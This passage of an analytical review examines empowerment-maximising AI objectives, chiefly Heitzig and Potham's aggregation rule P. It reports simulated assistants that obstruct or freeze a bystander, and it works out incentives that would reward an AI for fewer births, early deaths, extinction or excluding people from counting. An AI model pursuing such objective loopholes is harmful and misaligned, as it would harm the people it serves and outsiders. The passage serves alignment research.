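They also proved that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, raising effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for the average reward across people with different possible rewards. The proof assumes that these possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that they could eventually reach any state. Because the guarantee covers only the average, it doesn't protect a particular person whose goal lies in a state the assistant has closed off.

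The locked-door simulation by Heitzig and Potham was the first test here to use goal-attainment power. The robot first worked out how the human would behave for each goal they might have, cautiously assuming that the human expects the worst action the robot has not ruled out. It then learned its own behaviour by trial and error. The researchers set ζ to 2 and used a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

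The robot's five successful runs involved only one human, so it never had to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham's predictions about sharing resources between two people come from mathematical analysis of simplified cases.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* starts with a common complaint about coding assistants. The assistant suggests a large block of code, and the programmer accepts it but then has to repair the part where the assistant guessed wrong. The paper argues that a programmer has little influence over the future while typing something predictable, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer faces a real choice.

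To create training examples, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely each following token (a word or fragment of a word) was. They multiplied these probabilities together and ended the example before the product fell below a threshold, which was 0.80 in their simulations. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.41, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

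The calculation is only loosely connected to empowerment because it gives a rough upper limit on how much the programmer's next token could influence the program. The true influence can be much lower. For example, the wording of a comment is hard to predict but doesn't affect what the program does.

The researchers first tested the assistant with a language model, Gemma 3 27B, playing the programmer. On 554 programming problems, their training raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. Gemma had also written the training programs, which could have favoured the method, but the method still produced higher success rates than the alternatives when Llama 3.3 70B played the programmer.

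In a double-blind follow-up study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, trained with the new method. The other was the same model without that training and with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

| Measure | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained, capped at 20 tokens |
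|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants also found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but with only 18 people, that could easily be chance. The averages imply that each participant accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, and that the trained assistant wasted fewer suggestions.

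The researchers attribute the preference to the empowerment objective. A simpler possibility is that people like an assistant that interrupts less, since the untrained one made 60% more suggestions and its suggestions were nearly twice as long. Comparing the trained assistant with one that lacks the empowerment training but makes equally few and equally short suggestions would help separate these explanations. All the tests used competition-style problems, which differ from most everyday programming.

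The programmers in this study could reject any suggestion, so a wrong one in the editor only took them a moment to read. The researchers propose extending the method to agents that predict when a person would take an action and then take it automatically. A wrong prediction by such an agent could take a decision away from the person.

### Harm to bystanders

All of these assistants served everyone whose options mattered in the test. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. Each of its simulated 25-square grids contains a user, a bystander and an assistant that works only for the user. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, score a point on arrival and receive a new goal. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move boxes.

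The researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment under a trained assistant and under one that acted at random. To estimate it, they fixed the bystander's first move, made all other moves random and measured how well that first move predicted the bystander's position three steps later. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random one.

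| What the assistant could do | Assistant raises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box in the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives are small enough to be due to chance in the first two rows but not in the last two, where the assistant that raised empowerment did less harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it gets in the bystander's way less often.

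The gap is widest in the last row, where the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. The goal-inferring assistant probably treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to prevent them. Because its restraint came from this assumption, an assistant designed with a different model of bystanders might freeze them more.

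These percentages measure how often the bystander lost, not how much. The researchers counted any loss, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander at random could score close to 50%. The layouts are also not a random sample of shared spaces, because the program that generated them was designed to place boxes around the user.

In one of the worst cases, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. The bystander kept trying to reach the square and failed. In another, an assistant that could also pull boxes sometimes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.

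In another layout, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant could have freed it by moving one box. The assistant left the box in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner, so moving it brought no gain. Nothing in the assistant's objective rewarded harming the bystander. An assistant likewise has no reason to work to expand the options of people outside the population it counts, unless doing so also helps someone inside it.

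Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which a bystander must lose empowerment overall. They define a trade-off move as one that raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with the random assistant. Suppose that, after discounting, the trained assistant makes the equivalent of ten more trade-off moves than the random one, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. Together, those moves lower it by at least two bits. If everything else the assistant does raises it by at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least half a bit worse off. The theorem explains where the loss comes from, but it can't be used to predict how often an assistant will make such moves.

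In a separate set of 110 layouts, the user and bystander each had to collect a key before entering a goal. An assistant that raised only the user's empowerment lowered the bystander's in 106 of these layouts (96%). In the main experiment, the rate for this objective never exceeded 56%, so the frequency of harm depends heavily on the environment's design.

The researchers then trained an assistant to raise the sum of both people's empowerment, weighted equally. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander reached more goals on average and the user reached fewer. Yang and colleagues note that there is no objective way to decide how much weight each person should get. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each of them can take, which may be unrealistic.

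### Few people, short runs and no births

Only 38 real people took part in these experiments, 20 in the spacecraft game and 18 in the programming study. The other "humans" were programs, most of which followed fixed rules. For example, Yang and colleagues' bystander never learned to avoid the assistant or changed its habits after being repeatedly obstructed. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

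The failures are more informative than the successes. One grid in which an assistant blocks a path or stands on someone's goal is enough to prove that the objective can produce such behaviour. A success in the same grid is weaker evidence of safety, because the assistant had few opportunities to do harm.

None of the six papers includes an experiment in which the number of people changes. Each simulation starts with a fixed list of agents, and nothing the assistant or a simulated person does can add to it. To test how these assistants affect population, researchers would need to include an action that creates a new person. They would also have to decide in advance whether the new person's options count towards the objective, and that decision could largely determine the result.

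The runs would also have to be far longer. Yang and colleagues looked three steps ahead in episodes of 50 steps. Heitzig and Potham's discount factor of 0.99 per step makes a robot patient in a small grid, but if each step were a day, a newborn's options at age 20 would have a weight of about 10⁻³².

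## How adding up options across people sets the favoured population size

The number of people was fixed in the experiments, so the aggregation rule was never used to compare populations of different sizes. If an AI's decisions affected births or the food supply, its aggregation rule would also determine which population size scored higher. Some rules give almost any larger population a higher score, while others lower the score for every extra person unless that person's presence helps everyone else.

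Few researchers have dealt with this choice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove their results for a single human and leave groups to later work. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, an essay replying to Cannell, suggests asking whether any given action gives more options "to the highest number of beings". But when resources are scarce, having more beings can leave each with fewer options. Heitzig and Potham go further and derive their rule for many people from explicit axioms.

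### One pot of resources

Suppose n people share 1,000 units of resources equally, and a person with r units has a power of I = log₂(1 + r) bits. One unit gives one bit, three units give two bits and seven give three, so each further bit takes more units than the last.

An AI could add up everyone's bits, take the mean, or look only at the person with the fewest. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 rule, which they call P, is

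P = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξI)

The positive exponent ξ (xi) sets the strength of inequality aversion. With ten people, each has 100 units and therefore log₂ 101 bits. If ξ is 1, each person contributes 1/101, so the sum is 10/101 and P is about 3.3.

| Number of people | Bits per person | Sum of bits | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 67 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 346 | −3.2 |
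| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | −9.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 1,375 | −13.2 |

Everyone has an equal share, so the second column gives both the mean and the score of the worst-off person. An AI that maximised the sum would favour more people, because the sum keeps rising towards a ceiling of about 1,443 bits even as each person's power shrinks to almost nothing. An AI that maximised the mean, the worst-off score or P would favour fewer people.

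These figures are arithmetic from the formulas, combined with an invented link between resources and power. Heitzig and Potham do not calculate them.

The result for the sum depends on the invented link between money and power. Heitzig and Potham think it plausible that power rises in direct proportion to money, because a rich person can pay others to make independent choices on their behalf. In that case the sum would be the same for 10 people as for 10,000. If power rose more than proportionally, the sum would be highest when one person had the whole pot. P falls as the number of equal shares grows, both under the invented link and under these two alternatives.

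### The axioms behind P

Heitzig and Potham derive P from these axioms, which they number P0 to P8:

- P depends only on each person's individual power (P0), and it makes no difference who has which amount (P1).
- P changes smoothly, and it rises whenever one person's power rises and nobody else's changes (P2).
- If a person has the same power in two situations, that amount has no effect on which situation ranks higher (P3).
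- Adding an "all powerful" person, whose power tends to infinity, leaves P unchanged (P4).
- Discounting everyone's chances of reaching their goals by the same factor leaves the ranking of situations unchanged (P5).
- Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the two do not swap places (P6).
- Some losses are so serious that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them (P7).
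- When there is only one person, their score for two unrelated areas of life is the sum of the scores for each (P8).

A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu shows that, for a fixed number of people, the axioms up to P3 allow only rules that apply some function f to each person's power, add up the results and then rescale the total. The sum and the mean are examples. P4 also requires f to be the same for every population size and to approach zero as a person's power tends to infinity.

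P5 narrows f to three shapes. Discounting every chance by the same factor takes the same number of bits away from everyone, and only these shapes give the same rankings after such a shift: a straight line, which amounts to the ordinary sum; a curve that climbs ever more steeply; and a curve that lies below zero and flattens as it rises. Heitzig and Potham use either P6 or P7 to eliminate the first two, which leaves f(I) = −2^(−ξI), apart from a constant multiplier. P8 then fixes the logarithm in front.

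P4 would have been enough to rule out the first two shapes as well. Both rise without limit, so one person with unlimited power would dominate the total instead of leaving it unchanged. Anyone who accepts P4, P5 and the earlier axioms must therefore also accept inequality aversion.

Suppose one person has one bit and another has three. With ξ = 1, P is about 0.68. If the stronger person gives up a bit to the weaker one, both have two bits and P rises to 1, while the mean stays at two. According to Heitzig and Potham (2025), when people have many options, taking one option from a person is acceptable only if someone equally powerful gains at least two, or someone with twice as many options gains at least five.

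### Why a newcomer never raises P directly

Heitzig and Potham call P4 "Disempowerment Focus". They worry mainly that people will lose power, so they want the most powerful people to carry very little weight, and none in the limit. P4 is the only one of the nine axioms that compares a group with a larger group, though they do not present it as a view about population size.

Under P4, if everyone else's power stays the same, adding a person lowers P unless the newcomer's power is infinite. Anyone with finite power adds a positive amount, 2^(−ξI), to the sum inside the logarithm, which reduces P. Suppose an eleventh person joins the ten people with 6.7 bits each, without taking any of their resources. P falls from 3.34 to 3.20 if the newcomer also has 6.7 bits, and to −0.14 if the newcomer has no power. A newcomer can raise P only by making other people more powerful, and only if this shrinks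 those people's terms by more than the newcomer's own term adds.

The formula gives its highest value, plus infinity, when the sum includes no people. Whether an AI could exploit this depends on how its designers count people who have died.

The derivation also shows what the designers could have done instead. Without P4, f could include a constant:

f(I) = 2^(−ξc) − 2^(−ξI)

A newcomer would then raise the total if they had more than c bits, lower it if they had fewer, and leave it unchanged if they had exactly c. P4 removes the constant, which is equivalent to setting c at infinity. With the 1,000-unit pot, ξ = 1 and c at one bit, the total of f over everyone is highest at about 414 people, with 1.8 bits each.

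### What each doubling of the population has to deliver

When everyone has equal power, the formula for P simplifies to

P = ξI − log₂ n

Each doubling of the population adds one to log₂ n. Growth therefore raises P only if each doubling gives every person more than 1/ξ extra bits. If ξ is 1, the value Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, P is the logarithm of the ratio of each person's effective number of goals to the number of people. For P to rise when the population grows by 1%, each person's effective number of goals must then grow by more than 1%.

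The world's population doubled from about four billion in 1974 to eight billion in 2022. Assuming everyone had equal power within each year, this version of P would rank 2022 above 1974 only if each person's effective number of goals had more than doubled.

| Rule | What must happen to each person's bits for a doubling of the population to raise the score |
|---|---|
| Sum | They fall by less than half |
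| Mean or worst-off score | They rise |
| P with ξ = 1 | They rise by more than 1 |
| P with ξ = 2 | They rise by more than 0.5 |
| P with ξ = 3 | They rise by more than 0.33 |

Heitzig and Potham introduced ξ to govern inequality between people, but it also affects how the objective values an extra person. A designer who chose ξ only for fairness would therefore settle a question about population without noticing. A larger ξ gives power per person more weight relative to the number of people, so it makes population growth more attractive where growth empowers people and less attractive where crowding reduces their power. As ξ becomes very large, P divided by ξ approaches the score of the worst-off person. As ξ approaches zero, differences in power stop affecting P, which comes to depend only on the number of people and is higher when there are fewer.

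P describes a single moment, and the full objective combines its values over time. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe the opposite order, in which the AI first computes each person's lifetime power and then combines the results across people. They say the opposite order is more popular in welfare philosophy, while theirs is more common in applied economics. Both orders use the same formula to combine people, so the trade-off rate per doubling stays at one, but in the alternative it applies to everyone whose lifetime enters the sum.

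### Humanity as a single agent

Designers could also avoid adding up individual scores by treating everyone as one agent and measuring the channel capacity of the whole group. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, by Capdepuy and two of the inventors of empowerment, Polani and Nehaniv, laid groundwork for this. It extended the information-theoretic picture of a single agent to several agents and examined the effect of coordination.

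van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, define joint empowerment as the capacity of the channel from all agents' actions together to the next state of the world. They describe it as the agents' collective empowerment "if seen as a single organism". It can never be lower than the empowerment of any one member. They used it as an extra reward for simulated agents learning to cooperate, partly because measuring the influence of every agent on every other becomes too slow in large groups. They did not propose it as a goal for an AI that looks after people.

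Yang and colleagues use "joint empowerment" differently in their experiments, to mean the sum of the user's and the bystander's separate scores. In one of their layouts, both people had more empowerment with an assistant that raised this sum than with one that acted at random.

If everyone controls a separate part of the world, joint capacity equals the sum of individual capacities, so in the 1,000-unit example it could favour crowding just as the sum does. If people's control overlaps, joint capacity grows more slowly as people are added. A thousand people who can all operate the same two light switches have two bits between them, the same as one person would. But an extra person who uses no resources can never lower joint capacity, because the best joint plan could have that person do nothing.

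Joint capacity also does not depend on who has control. Two people who each control one light switch have a joint capacity of two bits, which stays the same if one of them takes both switches. P with ξ = 1, by contrast, falls from 0 to −0.32. Joint capacity also assumes perfect coordination. If a safe opens only when two people turn their keys together, the pair has one bit, even if they are strangers who will never agree to open it. An AI could score highly on this objective while leaving most individuals with no control over anything.

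In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention, but do not develop, a compromise that would score every possible group of people, using goals that its members could reach together, and then apply P to all the groups. If a group's power is the sum of its members' power and ξ is 1, the ten people in the first example would still score about 3.3. The thousand people with one bit each would score about −585 instead of −9, because they can form roughly 10³⁰¹ groups and each one adds a term to the sum in P. Including groups would make the formula penalise large populations of weak individuals much more heavily.

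### When more people widen everyone's options

The pot of resources is a pessimistic example, because the people in it only consume. Real people also produce, invent and keep each other company, and some goals, such as singing in a choir, can't be achieved alone.

The economist Charles Jones developed the most influential version of the optimistic case. Any number of people can use an idea at the same time, unlike a loaf of bread. A larger population contains more researchers, who find more ideas, and each idea can raise everyone's income. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones allowed for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out. Long-run growth in income per person then depends on growth in the number of researchers, and so ultimately on population growth.

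In models of this type, long-run income per person is proportional to the population raised to some power. Jones has used an exponent of about one-third for the United States, which means that each doubling of the population raises income per person by about 26%. If a person's effective number of goals rises in proportion to income, which neither Jones nor Heitzig and Potham assume, each doubling adds one-third of a bit per person. That would raise the sum, the mean and the worst-off score, but it would raise P only if ξ were greater than 3.

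Jones's later paper *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) examines what happens if the population shrinks instead. He contrasts two futures. In the "Expanding Cosmos", population and living standards both keep growing. In the "Empty Planet", new ideas stop coming and living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes. In his simplest model, if income is growing by 2% a year when the population begins to shrink by 1% a year, income eventually levels off at about 7.4 times its starting value.

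Under the same assumption about income, P with ξ = 1 eventually gives the vanishing society of the Empty Planet a higher score than the Expanding Cosmos, and the gap keeps widening. On the Empty Planet, each person gains up to 2.9 bits, and P gains another bit each time the population halves, which happens about every 69 years. In the Expanding Cosmos, each doubling of the population gives everyone a third of a bit but takes a full bit off P for the larger number of people, so P keeps falling. This result follows from combining the two formulas, and neither Jones nor Heitzig and Potham state it.

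Congestion works against the benefits of ideas. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* models it by treating each agent's actions as a signal and everyone else's actions as noise, which reduces the agent's ability to influence its own future. In the simplest version of this channel, capacity is ½ log₂(1 + signal strength / noise strength). Suppose an agent's signal has strength 15, the background noise has strength 1, and each other agent adds noise of strength 1. An agent alone has a capacity of 2 bits. With five agents, each has 1 bit, and with 15, each has half a bit. The total rises from 2 to 5 to 7.5 bits but never exceeds about 10.8, however many agents are added. Apart from the factor of one-half, this is the same curve as in the shared pot.

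Treating other people purely as noise leaves out queues, traffic rules and contracts, which exist to stop people from getting in each other's way. Some things remain fixed in supply, such as land in a city centre. If a person loses a tenth of a bit when their share of the fixed resources is halved, each doubling of the population adds a third of a bit through ideas and takes away a tenth through crowding. The net gain of 0.23 bits raises the mean, but P rises only if ξ is greater than about 4.3. Whether ideas or crowding has the larger effect is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a village and a planet.

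If AI does the research, computing power would set the pace of new ideas, and a larger population would no longer speed them up. Jones mentions the possibility that automation could keep living standards growing while the population declines. Each doubling of the population would add almost nothing to a person's options through ideas, but crowding would still remove some. The mean, the worst-off score and P would all favour fewer people, unless company and cooperation offset the loss from crowding.

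An AI powerful enough to act on such an objective across a whole society could probably also do much of the research. Success would widen the gap between the rules, because goal-attainment power has an upper limit. A person with 1,000 possible goals can have at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Once an AI had brought everyone close to that limit, it could raise P substantially only by having fewer people in the sum. An AI maximising the plain sum could instead gain another 10 bits for each person it added. The two objectives would differ most in a world of abundance, where scarcity no longer limits either of them.

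### The same problem in population ethics

Philosophers usually compare populations by welfare, or how well people's lives go. The total view favours the population with the largest sum of welfare, and the average view favours the one with the highest mean. The critical-level view, which Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed in 1984, subtracts a fixed level from each person's welfare before summing, so adding anyone below that level makes things worse.

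The first two views correspond to the sum and the mean of people's bits. A critical-level version of the sum would subtract a fixed number of bits, the critical level, for each person. With the 1,000-unit pot and a critical level of one bit, the best population is about 302 people with 2.1 bits each. P is also structured like a critical-level view, but it gives extra weight to the weakest people and sets the critical level at infinity.

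In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described how the total view leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion. However large and happy a population is, some far larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Adding up bits across people has a similar consequence. Ten billion people with 20 bits each have 200 billion bits, while a trillion people with 0.3 bits each have 300 billion, although 0.3 bits is far less than one free choice between two outcomes. The comparison with Parfit is imperfect, because the number of options people have doesn't determine how happy they are.

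The sum also needs a zero point, which a technical detail of the measure provides. In the 2026 paper, power cannot be negative, so adding a person never directly lowers the sum. In the 2025 version, a person at the mercy of chance can have negative power, and adding them would lower the sum. The designers chose the zero point to keep the formula well behaved, but under a plain sum it would determine whether a very powerless person's existence counted for or against the outcome.

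P avoids the repugnant conclusion but has the opposite problem. When ξ is 1, eight billion people with 20 bits each (about a million options) have a P of −12.9. A single person with zero bits has a P of 0, so the formula ranks a world with one powerless person above a world of eight billion people with far more freedom. Adding one powerless person to any population also lowers P by less than adding two million people with 20 bits each.

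Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable. His theorem in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) uses five conditions, which are roughly as follows:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
2. Lifting enough people from a very low level to a very high one can outweigh a slight loss to one person.
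3. Raising enough worse-off people can justify slightly lowering one better-off person to the same level.
4. For some number of bad lives, adding them is never better than adding any number of good lives.
5. For some group of people with excellent lives, adding that group is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

No ranking of populations can satisfy all five conditions, though each sounds modest. The theorem concerns welfare, so applying it to options requires some level of power that counts as bad. If negative power counts as bad, every rule that adds up or compares individual scores violates at least one condition. The sum violates the fifth. The worst-off rule violates the second, because under it no gain to others can outweigh even a slight loss to the weakest person. The mean and P violate the fourth.

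In 2025, Heitzig and Potham remarked that any other approach to aligning AI would face the same issues with population ethics. That is fair, since an AI that satisfied people's preferences would also need a way to compare populations. But designers can choose which of the theorem's conditions to give up, and P4 is an extreme choice because it counts every additional person with finite power as making the outcome worse. A finite critical level would be less extreme, but it would still violate the fourth condition, because adding enough people with good lives just below that level would count as worse than adding a few people with terrible ones.

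## How the unborn, the dead and copies are counted

An aggregation rule combines the scores of a list of people. In both of their papers, Heitzig and Potham write this list as a fixed set, so nobody joins it at birth or leaves it at death. A fixed list works in a grid with one human and a locked door. But an AI that ran for decades in a real society would need a rule for scoring people before they are born and after they die, and the choice of rule can reverse what P rewards.

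### Four conventions for birth and death

Designers could score a person who does not yet exist at zero bits or leave that person out of the sum. They have the same choice for the dead, so there are four possible conventions.

Suppose eight people have 10 bits each and ξ is 1. Each contributes 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, so the sum is 8/1,024 and P is 7. A ninth person is then born, has 10 bits throughout life and dies, while the other eight stay at 10 bits. The table shows P at each stage. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss the four conventions, and all the figures here come from applying their formula.

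| Convention | P before the birth | P during the ninth life | P after the death | What the AI gains from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unborn and dead both left out | 7 | 6.83 | 7 | Fewer births and earlier deaths |
| Unborn left out, dead at zero | 7 | 6.83 | −0.01 | No births, and long lives for the living |
| Unborn at zero, dead left out | −0.01 | 6.83 | 7 | Early births followed by early deaths |
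| Unborn and dead both at zero | −0.01 | 6.83 | −0.01 | Early births and long lives |

The large jumps occur because a person with zero bits adds 2⁰, or 1, to the sum, 128 times as much as the eight living people add together. The same birth therefore lowers P by 0.17 if the unborn are left out of the sum and raises it by about 6.8 if the child was already included at zero.

#### Leaving the dead out

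If the dead drop out of the sum, the death of one of the original eight raises P from 7 to 7.19. Because the formula gives extra weight to the least powerful, the gain is larger when the person who dies has little power. Suppose a ninth person has only 2 bits, which puts P at 1.96. Helping them reach 10 bits would raise P to 6.83, but their death would raise it slightly more, to 7.

Other people's dependence on the person weakens this incentive. Among equals, a death lowers P if even one survivor loses more than one bit as a result, and a child who loses a parent could easily lose that much. The incentive is therefore strongest when the person is both weak and isolated.

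#### Keeping the dead at zero

A score of zero after death strongly protects the living. In the group of eight, no increase in the other seven people's power could make up for one death, because the dead person's term alone keeps P at or below zero.

But everyone eventually dies, so if the unborn are not counted, each birth adds a person who will score zero permanently after death. Suppose a newcomer has 10 bits of power for 80 years, and the AI discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 a year and adds up the terms inside P over time. The years after the newcomer's death then count against the birth about 830 times as heavily as the years of life. More power during life would not reduce the later penalty, so the AI would do best to extend existing lives and avoid creating new people who will die.

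A growing number of dead people also weakens soft maximisation. Suppose an AI chooses once between leaving the eight people with 10 bits each and leaving them with none. With a degree of maximisation of 5, the value Heitzig and Potham used in their 2025 simulation, it would almost never choose the second option. If the sum also included 1,000 dead people at zero bits, the two options would have nearly equal totals, and the AI would pick the better one only about 51% of the time. A thousand unborn people at zero bits would have the same effect.

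#### Putting the unborn on the list

Giving both the unborn and the dead zero bits rewards births and long lives, so it looks like the most humane convention, but it requires someone to decide how many unborn people are on the list. If the list is infinite, P is minus infinity whatever the AI does. If it has nine places, the ninth birth raises P by 6.8 and a tenth lowers it by 0.15, so the length of the list acts as a population target.

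This convention also biases P towards crowding. With 16 places on the list, 16 people with 1 bit each score slightly higher than eight people with 10 bits each and eight unborn. This is a small-scale version of the repugnant conclusion.

#### Zero is a choice too

A dead agent has zero empowerment by definition, but its goal-attainment power is not automatically zero. In the 2026 version, other people can bring about a person's goals. If a dead person's two listed goals are "the lamp is off" and "the lamp is on", and someone else is about to switch the lamp on, the formula gives the dead person 0.99 bits with a discount factor of 0.99 and ζ = 2. In the 2025 version, which allows negative power, a dead person could score well below zero. Designers who want the dead to score zero have to add that rule.

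### Empty worlds and early endings

If the dead are left out, an AI could get an infinite score by leaving nobody alive, because P gives an empty list an infinite score. Soft maximisation would not prevent this. In the 2026 design, the AI calculates an action's weight by taking the expected value of 2^(−L), where L is the long-run score of the state that follows, and raising it to a negative power. If an action were certain to empty the world at the next step, this expected value would be zero and the weight infinite, so the AI would always choose that action.

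A related problem remains even if nobody dies. In the 2025 paper, the AI's reward at each step is

reward = −(sum over all people of 2^(−ξI))^η

where η (eta) discourages the AI from trading power at one time for power at another. The reward is negative whenever anyone on the list has finite power, and the AI adds up the discounted rewards over time. Each further step therefore makes the total worse. Programmers often give a game-playing agent a small penalty per step precisely so that it finishes sooner.

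With the eight people at 10 bits each and the paper's η of 1.1, the reward is about −0.0048 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is −0.48 if the process continues forever and −0.0048 if it stops after one step. Stopping early therefore gives a higher total because the reward is negative, though Heitzig and Potham do not point this out.

The revised objective has the same property. One of the 2026 axioms requires that adding a final moment in which everyone has unlimited power leaves the long-run score unchanged. In the resulting formula, adding any moment with finite power lowers the score. With η set to 1, the eight people's long-run score is 7 if the process stops after one moment and 0.36 if it continues forever.

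An AI could exploit this if the designers stop the calculation when the last person dies, because extinction would then end the penalties. If they keep the calculation running and count the eight dead people at zero bits, the 2025 formula gives a total of about −985, which makes extinction a very bad outcome. Making every possible future in the model the same length would remove the gain from stopping early, but if the dead were left out, the empty years would still carry no penalties.

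The alternative order of calculation starts with each person's lifetime power. For this version, Heitzig and Potham suggest that life expectancy could inform how heavily the AI weighs a person's later power. But the formula again adds a penalty for each year, so a shorter life expectancy, represented by a lower yearly factor, would give the same yearly power a higher lifetime score. Someone with a constant 10 bits has a lifetime score of 3.4 if the factor is 0.99, and 6.7 if it is 0.9.

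### Cannell's predictions about reproduction and uploading

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell makes the most direct predictions about population in this literature. He writes that an AI serving a narrow group of specific people "may seek to end reproduction". He expects this tendency to weaken as that group broadens towards humanity in general. He says the result depends on how the AI defines and recognises the agents it is supposed to empower.

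His reasoning is mainly that raising children takes far more resources than sex does, so an AI designed to benefit only certain adults has a reason to discourage them from raising children. The same is true if the AI maximises the power of a fixed list of people that excludes future children. Unless a child later makes the listed people more powerful, the child adds nothing to the score and uses time and money that those people could have used.

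Cannell's more hopeful prediction about broad targets depends on the aggregation rule, which he leaves open. If the AI adds up everyone's bits, a new person usually raises the total. If it maximises P and leaves out the unborn, including all of humanity does not help, because each new person still adds a penalty. Suppose ξ is 1, the two parents start with equal power, and the child will have as much power as each parent started with and affect nobody else. If the parents gain equally, each must gain more than one bit for the birth to raise P. A larger gain to one parent can make up for a smaller gain to the other, but a gain to only one is never enough.

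He also finds it plausible that an AI working to empower humans would want them to upload their minds onto computers, and that it would "reduce the human biological population". He sees this as continuing a trend already visible among richer and better-educated people. The comparison is weak evidence for what an AI would do, because people in rich countries have had fewer children for many reasons, and most of them were not trying to maximise their options.

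The way the dead are counted also matters for uploading if the process destroys the brain. If the AI doesn't regard the upload as the same person, one of the eight people has died, which raises P by 0.19 when the dead are left out and lowers it by about 7 when they stay at zero. Cannell says the AI must be able to find the same agent in its predictions of the future, and he acknowledges that this is a challenge for any realistic version of the measure. A reader who replied to his essay was unsure whether uploads on ordinary hardware would fully count as people, and did not want society to take irreversible political steps until that was resolved.

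### Copied minds and the boundary of humanity

Creating another software mind doesn't require a pregnancy or a childhood. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), point out that digital minds could multiply as fast as the hardware to run them becomes available. Copying minds would be an easy way for an AI that adds up everyone's empowerment in bits to raise its score. To gain 10 bits by helping an existing person, the AI would have to multiply the number of goals that person can reach by 1,024. Copying an upload with 10 bits once would achieve the same increase.

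P gives the opposite incentive. If an AI copied all eight people in the example and every copy also had 10 bits, P would fall from 7 to 6. If two of the original eight merged into one person, as Cannell imagines posthumans might choose to do, P would rise by 0.19, provided the merged person still had 10 bits. An AI following P would have a reason to encourage mergers and prevent copying, even if the people involved wanted the reverse.

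Designers could instead count all copies of a person as one. The AI would then gain nothing by copying people just to increase their number, but it could also delete all but one copy without this counting as a death. Copies that live apart develop different memories, friends and plans, so counting them as one person becomes harder to defend over time. Counting them separately from the moment they are made would restore the incentive to copy people, and any later cutoff would be arbitrary.

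Deciding who belongs on the list raises similar problems, and Heitzig and Potham do not propose a test for who counts as human. Cannell is open to an AI that empowers animals, aliens or the dead, and thinks a broader definition of agency would probably hold up better in the long run. He mentions work that defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects on the world. Some computer programs might meet that definition, and an AI could make enormous numbers of them.

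A narrow boundary is dangerous in a different way, because excluding people can raise the score. Under P, adding a ninth person with zero bits lowers the original group's score from 7 to −0.01. Reclassifying that person as non-human would restore the 7 without changing anything in their life. Another reader of Cannell's essay described a human version of this risk. Someone disturbed by another person's helplessness can help them, avoid thinking about them, or stop regarding them as someone who matters, and it is unclear how to train an AI to reliably do the first. If the AI's own model decides who is human, mistakes about severely disabled people, embryos or uploads could persist because they improve the score.

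### Making people happy and making happy people

Person-affecting views in population ethics offer one way to avoid rewarding or penalising births. They hold, roughly, that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Jan Narveson gave the best-known statement of the idea in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." An AI that applied this idea to people's options would empower whoever exists without creating people in order to empower them.

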